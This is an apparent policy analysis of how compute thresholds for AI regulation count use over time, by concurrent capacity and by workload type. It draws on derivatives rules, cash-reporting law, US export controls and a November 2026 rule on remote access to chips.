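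A firm can also lower a month-end reading by shrinking its positions for a day. The risk is greater under the EU's rules on collateral for uncleared derivatives, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/2251* (2016) averages a group's contracts on only three dates, the last business days of March, April and May. EMIR partly addresses this problem. Under the UK's version, *Clearing, Reporting and Risk Mitigation of OTC Derivatives*, a firm that wants to leave the clearing regime must be able to show that its calculation does not lead to "a systematic underestimation" of its position. A supervisor could use this wording against a firm that cut its positions at every month-end, though perhaps not against one that had a single well-timed peak.

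Compute providers can easily avoid both problems because they can update a total from their billing records every day. A derivatives firm has to gather and value contracts from across its group.

EMIR also makes the calculation optional, but a firm that skips it has to clear as if it were over the thresholds. A compute rule could similarly let customers either supply the figures or accept the higher tier when the provider needs information that only they have, such as their use elsewhere.

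### Cash reports and the offence of splitting

US banks use a much shorter window. A bank has to file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. It adds together transactions at all its US branches if it knows they are by or for the same person, and it totals deposits and withdrawals separately. Cash that arrives over a weekend counts towards the next business day.

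Congress made structuring, the splitting of deposits to avoid these reports, a crime but did not change the one-day window. The offence covers transactions of any size, at one or more banks and on one or more days, if the person's purpose is to avoid the report. It applies even if no bank received more than $10,000 on any day.

Prosecutors have to prove that purpose. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required them to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Purpose would often be harder to prove for compute than for cash. Companies have ordinary reasons to stop a project in December, such as the end of a budget year, and a bill just under the threshold proves little by itself.

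A rolling window catches customers who split their use across the year end, without anyone having to prove a motive, so it should be the main safeguard against splitting. Making splitting an offence is still useful against customers who spread their use over accounts in different names or over several providers, because a longer window doesn't combine the use on those accounts.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly cap

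US export controls briefly contained a calendar-year limit on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. One of its exceptions, for small orders, let a recipient in most countries receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, equivalent to about 1,700 Nvidia H100s. Shipments from all exporters counted towards the same cap. The rule defined the recipient as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a company could not get a second allowance by ordering through a subsidiary.

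Because the count restarted each calendar year, a recipient could have taken 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January. The chips stayed in use after each restart, so a company that used its full allowance for three years would have owned 5,100. Even one year's allowance, run for twelve months at 40 percent utilisation, could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's limits for whole countries and for approved data-center companies did not restart, because they applied to the total installed base.

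Enforcement of the small-order cap depended heavily on the recipient. Before shipping, an exporter had to get a certificate that the recipient had not yet received 26.9 million TPP that year, and had to send a copy to the bureau within 30 days of the export. The rule's preamble described the certificate as also confirming that the new order would not take the recipient over the cap, but the certificate's prescribed wording left this out. A company that had already received 26 million TPP could therefore have truthfully signed it before an order for 10 million more. That order would have exceeded the cap, but the exporter could not have known this because it could not see other exporters' sales.

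Exporters also had to notify the bureau before making shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or roughly 200 H100s. Nine smaller shipments could have used up the cap. The bureau would have received a certificate for each, but the form called for a general description of the chips, not their TPP. The bureau would therefore have relied on the recipient, which had a duty to report when it reached the cap.

Nobody found out how well this would have worked. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The bureau formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists the small-order exception among the deleted parts. The new rule on remote access uses a capacity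 threshold and has no yearly count.

### Late detection, records and growing use

A twelve-month total can reach the threshold too late. If a new customer does a run of 1.2*T* at a steady rate over 60 days, its total reaches *T* on day 50, when five-sixths of the work is done. This is a serious problem if the provider doesn't start checking until then. With Egan and Heim's warning at 50 percent, the provider would start on day 25 and have another 25 days before the customer reached *T*. It can start even earlier if it adds reserved chip-hours to the total when the customer signs the contract. The remaining risk comes from customers who rent many chips without a reservation, and a second threshold, counted over 30 days or less, is the better protection against that.

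Record-keeping is a weaker objection. A rolling total needs one number per customer per day for the past year. For a million customers, that is 365 million numbers, or about 3 gigabytes of data. Converting chip-hours to FLOP takes more work if the calculation must include each customer's utilisation, but a calendar total has the same problem. The work increases when the count includes affiliates or other providers, or when a customer buys another company partway through the window and someone has to decide whose past use to include.

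The third difficulty, growth, has no permanent solution. If a customer uses a tenth of the threshold today and doubles its use every year, it will reach the threshold in a little over three years. A rolling window removes old use from the count but doesn't prevent this. Cash reporting shows what can happen when a threshold stays fixed. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in the early 1970s. More than fifty years later it was still $10,000, although prices had risen about sevenfold, and banks were filing some 20 million reports a year.

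Regulators can write increases into the rule in advance. The AI Diffusion Rule would have raised the limit for each approved data-center company in a country eightfold, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep such companies about twelve months behind the largest training clusters. Such schedules rest on forecasts, and regulators do not always follow them. The CFTC's swap limit was due to fall from $8 billion to $3 billion, but the 2018 rule fixed it at $8 billion.

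Growth in ordinary use is a reason to raise compute thresholds, while better training methods, like those behind the Claude models below 10^26, are a reason to lower them. No fixed schedule can resolve this conflict, because the right threshold depends on how fast each trend moves. A regular review is more suitable, especially if the law also says what should trigger an extra one. ESMA's *Final Report on draft technical standards amending EMIR clearing thresholds regime* (2026) includes such triggers for derivatives. For compute, a sensible trigger would be a sharp rise in the number of customers in the tier, which providers could report without naming them.

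## Counting capacity available at one time

A running total shows that a customer is large only after the customer has done much of the work. A threshold on concurrent capacity, the computing speed a customer can draw on at one time, avoids this delay. When a customer signs a contract for 10,000 chips, the provider knows the capacity that day, before the first job starts. The calculation is also simpler:

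Concurrent capacity = Σ (chips of each type available) × (TPP of that type)

The US export rules, in an unofficial copy on CustomsMobile, use the same method for licence applications. The applicant adds up the TPP of every chip to get the "aggregate TPP", which requires no utilisation figure or year of billing records.

However, capacity can be a poor guide to how much work a company does. Idle chips count in full, and a small cluster can do a large training run if it runs for long enough. In the earlier example, company V did 5 units of work in a single run, while its parent P did 4. Suppose V's run took 60 days and P spread its use evenly over the year, both using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation. V then held about 38.6 million TPP and P only 5.1 million, so V did only 25 percent more work with more than seven times the capacity.

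### The computing cluster in Executive Order 14110

The revoked Executive Order 14110 set a capacity threshold for computing clusters as well as a 10^26-operation threshold for models. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster was large if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

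That speed matched the order's threshold for models, because at 40 percent utilisation such a cluster does 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in 29 days. The order's duty on cloud companies combined the two thresholds, so a foreign customer's model qualified only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on such a cluster. A customer could easily have avoided this by using a cluster one-tenth slower, on which the same run would have taken only about three days longer.

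The order also did not specify which number format to use for the maximum speed. An Nvidia H100 can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit numbers and about twice as many in 8-bit. The advertised speed doubles again with "sparsity", a feature that skips some multiplications by zero. The threshold could therefore have meant about 101,000, 51,000 or 25,000 H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal of September 2024 excluded sparsity, which ruled out the lowest figure. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in one data center. A US company would have had to report every quarter if it had such a cluster or planned to acquire one within six months. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for clusters or models, but it never finished the rule.

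The AI Diffusion Rule limited capacity as a share of a company's total. Some approved data-center companies, with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside that group of countries. The condition, which CustomsMobile also reproduces, measured the total in aggregate TPP and included chips owned by the company's parents and subsidiaries. A company could therefore have raised the amount it was allowed to put outside the group by adding computing power inside it.

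### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The capacity threshold now in force comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

Like Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, the rule addresses a gap that let Chinese companies rent abroad the advanced US chips they could not buy. The bureau's earlier decisions had helped keep this gap open. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. The new rule only partly reverses that position, because the licence requirement applies to the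 chips and not to the rental service.

The new section, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a supplier to have a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use. Under export law, a supplier also "knows" if it is aware of a high probability that the chips will go to such a data center, or if it deliberately avoids finding out.

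Capacity suits this kind of rule better than a running total of compute used. The supplier has to decide whether it needs a licence before it ships the chips. At that point there is no computation to count, but the data center may already have contracts that show how much capacity its customers will get.

The licence requirement continues after delivery. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whoever makes that transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, then needs a licence, even if they had no role in the original sale. A change of use is enough to trigger the requirement, even if the chips stay where they are. The operator therefore has to recalculate the total whenever it signs or expands a contract with a covered customer.

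Data centers that were already above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue the service. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case. The control does not appear to cover data centers in the United States, because delivering a chip to one is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country.

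The rule also shows that a capacity threshold can't spare small customers all the paperwork. Data centers and chip exporters have to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the covered countries. An operator has to know which customers are covered before it can add up their capacity, so even a customer with 50 chips has to answer questions about its ownership.

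### One customer or all covered customers together

It is unclear whether the 12 million TPP applies to each covered customer or to all of them together. The rule's introduction describes the licence requirement in terms of access for "an entity", but a few lines later it refers to data centers that provide significant compute to "companies". Of the outside summaries, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) use the plural.

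Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same data center. At 15,824 TPP per chip, each has 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. The data center's supplier needs a licence if the threshold applies to the total, but not if it applies to each customer separately.

The bureau's stated purpose gives some support to the per-customer reading. The bureau wants to keep covered companies from training advanced models, and two unrelated companies with 400 chips each cannot do a run that needs 800 unless they cooperate. The wording also gives this reading some support, because the sentence that introduces the requirement is the one in the singular, although legal drafters often use the singular to include the plural.

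Reading the threshold as applying to each customer separately leaves a large gap. A data center could rent 758 H100s to each of 50 Chinese companies, 37,900 chips in all, without any of them passing the threshold, even if all 50 were subsidiaries of a single parent. The wording about ultimate parents identifies which companies the rule covers, but it does not require adding sister companies together. Counting all covered customers at a data center together closes this gap, and it fits a licence requirement that depends on what the data center provides.

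The per-customer reading is slightly closer to the wording, but the combined reading works better. Until the bureau clarifies the point, an operator that wants to be safe should count all its covered customers together. The comment period is a good time to ask about this, and Morrison Foerster lists how the rule aggregates compute among the issues that companies should consider raising. The answer may involve more than one part of the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the bureau has to interpret a threshold that it did not draft.

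### From 12 million TPP to a year's work

A TPP figure can be converted into the FLOP a customer could do in a year. For H100s working in 16-bit numbers, the steps are:

1. An H100's TPP is 989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 15,824.
2. 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3, so 758 chips are just under the threshold and the 759th crosses it.
3. 12,000,000 ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at peak.
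4. At 40 percent utilisation, the speed is 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
5. Over a year of 31,536,000 seconds, the work comes to about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The result is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A customer at the threshold would need more than ten years to reach 10^26.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule prevents the use of enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The arithmetic supports this for the largest training runs, but not for some smaller ones. Llama 3.1 405B took Meta 30.84 million chip-hours to train, which would be more than four and a half years on 758 H100s. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s but slower connections between chips. That run would take about five months on 758 H800s. DeepSeek-V3 is two years old and no longer near the frontier, but with better training methods, the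 same five months would now produce a stronger model.

The new threshold is also far below the one in Executive Order 14110. The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP for 16-bit operations and 800 million for 8-bit ones, which is 133 or 67 times the new threshold. The two differ because the order was meant to tell the government about the few largest clusters in the country, while the November rule restricts what companies from particular countries can rent.

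### Capacity thresholds and cumulative thresholds

Some customers would exceed one kind of threshold but not the other. The table compares a threshold of 12 million TPP with one of 10^25 FLOP over twelve months, for customers using H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

| Customer | Capacity (TPP) | Work in twelve months (FLOP) | Over 12 million TPP | Over 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips all year, 16-bit | 15.8 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
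| 700 chips all year, 16-bit | 11.1 million | 8.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 700 chips all year, 8-bit | 11.1 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 chips for 5 days, 16-bit | 158 million | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 chips reserved but idle | 15.8 million | 0 | Yes | No |

At these levels, the capacity threshold covers nearly every customer that the cumulative one does. A customer that always stays below 12 million TPP can pass 10^25 FLOP in a year only by using number formats with fewer bits or getting unusually high utilisation. The cumulative threshold, however, can miss a customer that has a large number of chips for only a few days, because its total for the year may stay below 10^25 FLOP.

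The main drawback of counting capacity is that it covers more customers. At the price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, a university group could exceed the capacity threshold by renting 800 H100s for a weekend for about $77,000, whereas 10^25 FLOP costs around $14 million. Covering these extra customers may be acceptable if the rule is limited to companies from embargoed countries, but a due diligence tier for all customers would cover many small research groups and start-ups.

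One remedy is to require a minimum duration, such as 30 days above the threshold, but then a customer could return some chips on day 29. A better one is to set the capacity threshold higher and derive it from the cumulative one:

Capacity threshold in TPP = work threshold × bit length ÷ (utilisation × seconds × 10^12)

Doing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, in 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, takes about 51 million TPP, or 3,250 H100s. A provider could check customers when they reserve that much capacity, and rely on the twelve-month total for those who use compute more slowly. Using both thresholds would catch large runs early without covering every short rental.

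### Number formats and newer chips

Because TPP includes bit length, an H100 has almost the same TPP in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A FLOP count doesn't adjust for bit length, so the customer with 700 chips in the table can double its yearly FLOP by switching to 8-bit, while its TPP barely changes.

The conversion is less stable for chips built mainly for short numbers. When number formats give different TPPs, the US export rules use the highest. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so their 8-bit TPP is 2.2 times their 16-bit TPP. If the 8-bit speed sets the TPP, a customer with 12 million TPP of Rubin chips has less than half the 16-bit speed of a customer with the same TPP in H100s.

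| Chips and format, at 12 million TPP | Peak operations per second | Work in a year at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 7.5 × 10^17 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| H100 or Rubin, 8-bit | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 3.4 × 10^17 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

The same capacity can therefore deliver from 4.3 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year. In practice the gap is usually smaller, because developers tend to get lower utilisation in 8-bit and few would buy Rubin chips to train in 16-bit. A regulator that wants TPP and FLOP thresholds to cover the same customers still has to state which format it assumes.

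A customer can also rent fewer chips before passing a fixed threshold if the chips are faster. Twelve million TPP is about 2,400 of Nvidia's A100s from 2020, 758 H100s or 333 of the later B200s. TPP correctly measures speed, but a company can pass the threshold just by replacing its rented chips one for one with faster ones.

### Reserved capacity and peak use

Customers rent chips in several ways. A reservation guarantees a fixed number of chips for months or years. On-demand customers take chips when they need them, up to a quota the provider sets for their account. Some customers also rent spare chips at a discount, but the provider can take these chips back at short notice.

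Under these arrangements, capacity can be counted in at least three ways. For a customer that has reserved 500 H100s, has a quota for another 400 on demand, and has never used more than 700 at once, the count could be 500, 900 or 700.

| What the rule counts | Chips | TPP | Over 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| Highest actual use | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
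| Reservation plus quota | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes |

Counting only reservations gives customers a reason to rent on demand instead. Counting the highest actual use is more accurate, but the provider learns the figure only afterwards, so the main advantage of a capacity threshold is lost. This method also needs a minimum duration for a peak, since an automatic system might add 300 chips for ten minutes.

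The reservation plus the quota is the best measure for most purposes. The November rule concerns "access" to computing power, which most naturally means what a customer can use, not what it has used. The provider also controls the quota, so it can cap an account at 758 H100s, and the customer then cannot pass the threshold without asking for more. A cumulative count offers no safeguard this simple, because the customer gets closer to the threshold with every hour of use.

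Quotas overstate capacity when many customers share the same chips. A provider with 1,000 spare H100s might give ten customers a quota of 400 each, assuming they will not all need the chips at once. The quotas add up to 4,000 chips, four times the number available. If a rule combines several customers, as one reading of the November rule does, the total should not exceed the number of chips the provider has.

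### Linked data centers

The November rule also applies the threshold across "linked data centers", because an operator could otherwise avoid it by putting half of a customer's chips in another building. Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites an operator connects and runs as a single system, sharing resources, spreading work and copying data between them. The connections can include "digital links". If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Malaysia from an operator that runs the two sites as one system, its combined capacity is 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold.

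Executive Order 14110's one-site condition reflected how developers usually trained models. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their results after every step, and distance makes this slow. For a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 400 H100s at each of two sites, the arithmetic for a step of 4 million tokens takes about 7.5 seconds. The sites then exchange about 200 gigabytes, at 2 bytes per parameter, which takes 16 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Each step therefore takes about three times as long as it would without the exchange.

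Developers can reduce this delay with faster connections or less frequent exchanges. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind also published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains by itself for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With an exchange every 500 steps, the 16 seconds add less than half a percent to the example's running time. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on chips spread over three continents. That model was small, and infrequent exchanges can make a model learn somewhat less from each step. Even so, a one-site condition would miss some serious training runs.

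The definition of linked data centers could be too broad. Large cloud companies routinely balance workloads and copy data between sites worldwide, so an operator's whole network might count as one data center. If the rule also combines all covered customers, a global provider could exceed 12 million TPP by renting 20 H100s to each of 38 Chinese companies in different countries.

The definition could also be too narrow, because it depends on how the operator runs its sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute serving covered customers from the rest. An operator could go further and cut the links between its sites, so that each had its own allowance of 12 million TPP. But a customer with chips at two unlinked sites can connect them over the internet and train with a method like DiLoCo. The words "digital links" might cover a connection the customer sets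 up itself, but the rest of the definition describes facilities that work as one system. A better test would add up all the capacity a customer can use for a single job, whoever provides the connection.

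## Which workloads count: training, inference and other computing

A capacity threshold counts every chip the same way, whether it is used to train a model, answer users' questions or forecast the weather. A count of work done can include only certain workloads, but someone then has to establish what the chips were doing.

### Kinds of computing

Training is computing that adjusts a model's parameters. It includes the final run that produces a released model and the research experiments before it, such as small trial runs, tests of new methods and large runs that the developer abandons.

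Inference means running a trained model without changing its parameters. It takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, while training takes 6, so inference compute overtakes pre-training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If it then processes a trillion tokens a day for users, inference will use that much compute again in 45 days.

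Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation both use inference to produce training data. The chips do the same arithmetic whether a model is writing exercises for another model or an email for a user. Only the later use of the text differs, and the customer may not have decided on that use yet. For example, a company that stores its chatbot's answers this year can train a new model on them next year.

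A rule that defined training as computing that changes a model's parameters would be easy to state, but it would leave out the generation step of reinforcement learning, which made up more than three-quarters of the total in the earlier example. Defining training by its purpose, as the EU does when it counts the generation of synthetic data, would include that step but be harder to check.

Some customers use the same chips for work unrelated to AI, such as simulating weather or molecules, rendering films or mining cryptocurrency.

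### The case for counting training only

Training creates most of a model's abilities, and few customers do it on a large scale. It also happens before anyone can use the model, so a check at that stage comes early. Inference is spread over many ordinary businesses. A company that has never trained a model might run someone else's 100-billion-parameter model for customer support. At a trillion tokens a day, it would use 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, about seven times the EU's training threshold.

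Most people who use AI do so through services that offer ready-made models, and don't rent chips themselves. Heim and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of a compute provider. If someone directs 10,000 AI agents through such a service, the data center's operator sees only the AI company's account. Counting inference at the data center would then put the AI company in a higher tier, where it probably is already, and the operator would learn nothing about the person directing the agents. Counting inference works better against customers who rent chips and run their own copy of a model, usually one whose developer has published the parameters.

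### More compute at run time

The main argument against counting only training is that a finished model can do better work if it uses more compute on each task. It can reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much compute on the puzzles, with no additional training.

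In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord distinguishes between scaling up inference when people use a model and scaling it up inside the developer's training process. In the first case, a threshold on training compute is a weaker guide to a model's ability, which depends partly on how much the user spends on inference. In the second, a developer pays for long reasoning once and trains the next model to reach similar answers more cheaply. Outsiders may then see little of the most capable systems, which run inside the company.

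Ord's later essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compared the effects of adding inference compute and reinforcement learning compute, using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. Raising a score from 20 to 80 percent took roughly 100 times as much inference compute but 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord read these figures off one company's charts for a few tests, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. If it is even roughly right, developers have a strong reason to keep improving performance by using more compute at run time, which a training-only count would exclude. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) extends the argument to improvements that come from outside the model.

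Inference also takes a lot of compute, though, and every task requires more. Ord points out that if the first models to match human workers need a great deal of inference compute, their developers will be able to run fewer copies at first than people had expected. That weakens the common worry that a developer could finish training a model and immediately run a huge workforce of agents on the same chips.

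A single threshold works poorly for agents, because a team could use them to do a lot of research or hacking while staying well below a threshold chosen for training. An agent that runs a 100-billion-parameter model and writes 50 tokens a second uses 10^13 FLOP/s. A thousand of them running continuously use about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so it would take about 32,000 agents to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, or 3,200 with a model ten times as large. Reading long documents adds to the total. The capacity threshold in the November 2026 rule has the same problem, because the thousand agents need only 25 H100-class chips at 40 percent utilisation, or 100 at 10 percent.

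The danger from agent teams is therefore a fairly weak reason to count inference at these levels. A much better reason is that developers use inference in training. In the earlier distillation example, counting only the student model's training would put the customer under 10^25, because it would leave out the inference that generated the teacher model's text, which took more than three times as much compute.

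### How AI companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference for users. The final training runs of released models cost about $480 million.

| OpenAI in 2024 | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
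| Final training runs | $0.48 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 65% |
| Inference for users | $2 billion | 29% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. They are uncertain because Epoch AI took the spending from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs itself, partly by guessing how many chips OpenAI had used and for how long. The figures are in dollars, so they match shares of FLOP only if each kind of work cost about the same per operation. The research figure also includes running models to produce training data, which a provider might well classify as inference.

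The percentages given earlier for Z.ai and MiniMax use more reliable totals, because both Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The costs of their final training runs are still estimates, and three companies are a small sample.

Inference's share has probably grown since 2024. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the cost of running OpenAI's models had quadrupled in 2025, which would bring it to around $8 billion. Inference would then have risen from 29 to 44 percent of the total if research spending doubled to $10 billion that year, or to 62 percent if research spending stayed flat.

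Anyone who changes what a rule counts should also change its threshold. If a company divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024 and used 10^25 FLOP for final training runs, it would have used about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Counting total use instead of final runs while keeping the threshold at 10^25 would make the rule about fifteen times stricter for that company.

### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

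Providers see how heavily the chips are used, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. Heim and colleagues think these measurements and billing records are probably enough to develop ways of recognising a large training run and measuring its compute. Learning more, such as what data the customer trained on, would require access to code and data.

Ordinary training runs at a steady load, with chips regularly exchanging data, whereas a service for users sends and receives small messages over the internet, and its load usually rises and falls with the time of day.

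Inference also tends to use less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does. An H100 can do about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. To generate the next token, the chip has to read every active parameter, at two bytes each, and do two operations with each parameter for every request it is handling. It therefore needs to handle about 300 requests at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, becomes the limit. With 30 requests, it runs at about a tenth of its peak speed.

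A provider that converted inference chip-hours to FLOP at the 40 percent utilisation typical of training would overstate fourfold the computing done by a customer whose chips ran at 10 percent. A rule that counts all workloads should either set a separate utilisation figure for inference or count chip-hours instead of FLOP.

Reinforcement learning looks much like inference, but a provider might notice the chips that train the model repeatedly sending new parameters to the chips that generate its outputs, about 200 gigabytes each time for a 100-billion-parameter model. Synthetic data generation involves no such transfers. The text goes into storage, and the chips' behaviour does not show whether the customer will train on it.

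Published error rates are of limited help. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang and colleagues used labelled jobs from a shared university cluster to test whether software could identify which family of neural network a job belonged to. With about a minute of readings from the chips, the best methods were correct about nine times in ten. But the jobs came from researchers who weren't trying to hide anything, and identifying a type of network is a different task from distinguishing training from inference. No error rate has yet been established for customers who disguise large runs, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems.

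Even a small labeling error can matter when a customer does much more of one kind of work than the other. Suppose a tier starts at 6.9 million training chip-hours a year, or about 10^25 FLOP, and the provider's software mislabels 10% of each kind of work.

| Customer | Training | Inference | Counted as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 7.5 million | 0 | 6.75 million |
| Large AI service | 2 million | 60 million | 7.8 million |

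The tier leaves out the small developer, which it should cover, and wrongly includes the service because a tenth of the service's huge inference load counts as training.

A customer that slowed its training from 40 to 10 percent utilisation to make it look like inference would need four times as many chip-hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $56 million instead of $14 million. Reinforcement learning can look like inference without being slowed, so a training-only count becomes less reliable as developers do more reinforcement learning.

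### Weather models, film studios and mining

Counting all use of AI chips avoids these errors. But it also covers customers who do no AI work, though fewer than one might expect.

Weather simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is 67 trillion operations per second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. An institute that rented 1,000 of these chips for a year would use 8.8 million chip-hours, enough to enter the tier above. At 40 percent utilisation, it would perform at most 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A FLOP count based on the chips' 64-bit speed would therefore keep the institute out of that tier without an exemption.

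A provider can sometimes confirm the number format. Nvidia's monitoring software separately reports how busy a chip's 64-bit circuits are, although the provider may not see these readings if the customer has full control of the machine. A developer would gain little by training in 64-bit to fake the readings, because training would be impractically slow.

Weather forecasting and AI workloads now overlap. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing regular forecasts from an AI model in February 2025. Such models can take very little compute to train. Google DeepMind trained its forecasting model GraphCast on 32 of Google's own chips in about four weeks, which would total around 2 × 10^22 FLOP even if the chips ran at full speed throughout.

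Film studios seldom want H100s, which lack ray-tracing circuits. They are more likely to rent chips such as Nvidia's L40S, which has those circuits and a TPP of about 5,900. A studio would need more than 2,000 of them at once to pass 12 million TPP. That could happen in the last weeks before a big release, and a capacity threshold would then cover the studio even if its total computing for the year was modest.

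Cryptocurrency mining is mostly a theoretical problem for a rule limited to AI chips. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do nothing else, and Ethereum, the largest currency mined on graphics chips, ended mining in September 2022. An exemption for mining would help few honest customers, and others could claim it falsely to avoid having their compute counted.

Heim and colleagues warn that an AI company linked to a provider might avoid being counted as a customer by describing its use as internal. They want the rules to cover such use. A counting rule needs the same provision, since some of the largest AI developers own their data centers.

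### The exemption for recommendation systems

The November 2026 rule on remote access targets computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so inference counts, but it exempts "commercial recommender systems". The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

According to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rule, the exemption covers only systems designed and used solely to rank, filter or recommend products or content based on users' behaviour or purchases. AI that creates new text, images, sound, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations, and neither does a larger system that contains such AI. The exemption also depends on reporting to the government.

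An online shop that ranks products based on a customer's past purchases would therefore be exempt. If the shop added an assistant that wrote a paragraph about why the customer might like each product, the combined system would no longer be exempt.

The bureau's reason is sensible, since recommending products does not help anyone design a weapon. But it concerns what the software does, while the licence covers chips that can do many other things. Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s abroad and uses 1,400 for recommendations and 600 for a chatbot. The chatbot's share is 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold. If the rule subtracts the exempt chips, the company can move another 200 to the chatbot in one evening and pass 12 million TPP without any visible change in its contract. If any mixed use ends the exemption, the full 31.6 million TPP counts from the start. The second reading is much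 easier to enforce, and it fits the requirement, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, that the computing power serve only recommendation systems.

Recommendation systems used to be easier to tell apart from language models. Older ones spent much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables of users and products, and did little arithmetic. OneRec, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou described in 2025, generates the identifiers of videos piece by piece, much as a language model generates tokens. Kuaishou reported utilisation of 23.7 percent in training and 28.8 percent in inference, which is in the same range as many language models. OneRec would probably still be exempt, because it selects existing videos and does not make new ones. But a provider that saw only the load on the chips could easily confuse it with a language model.

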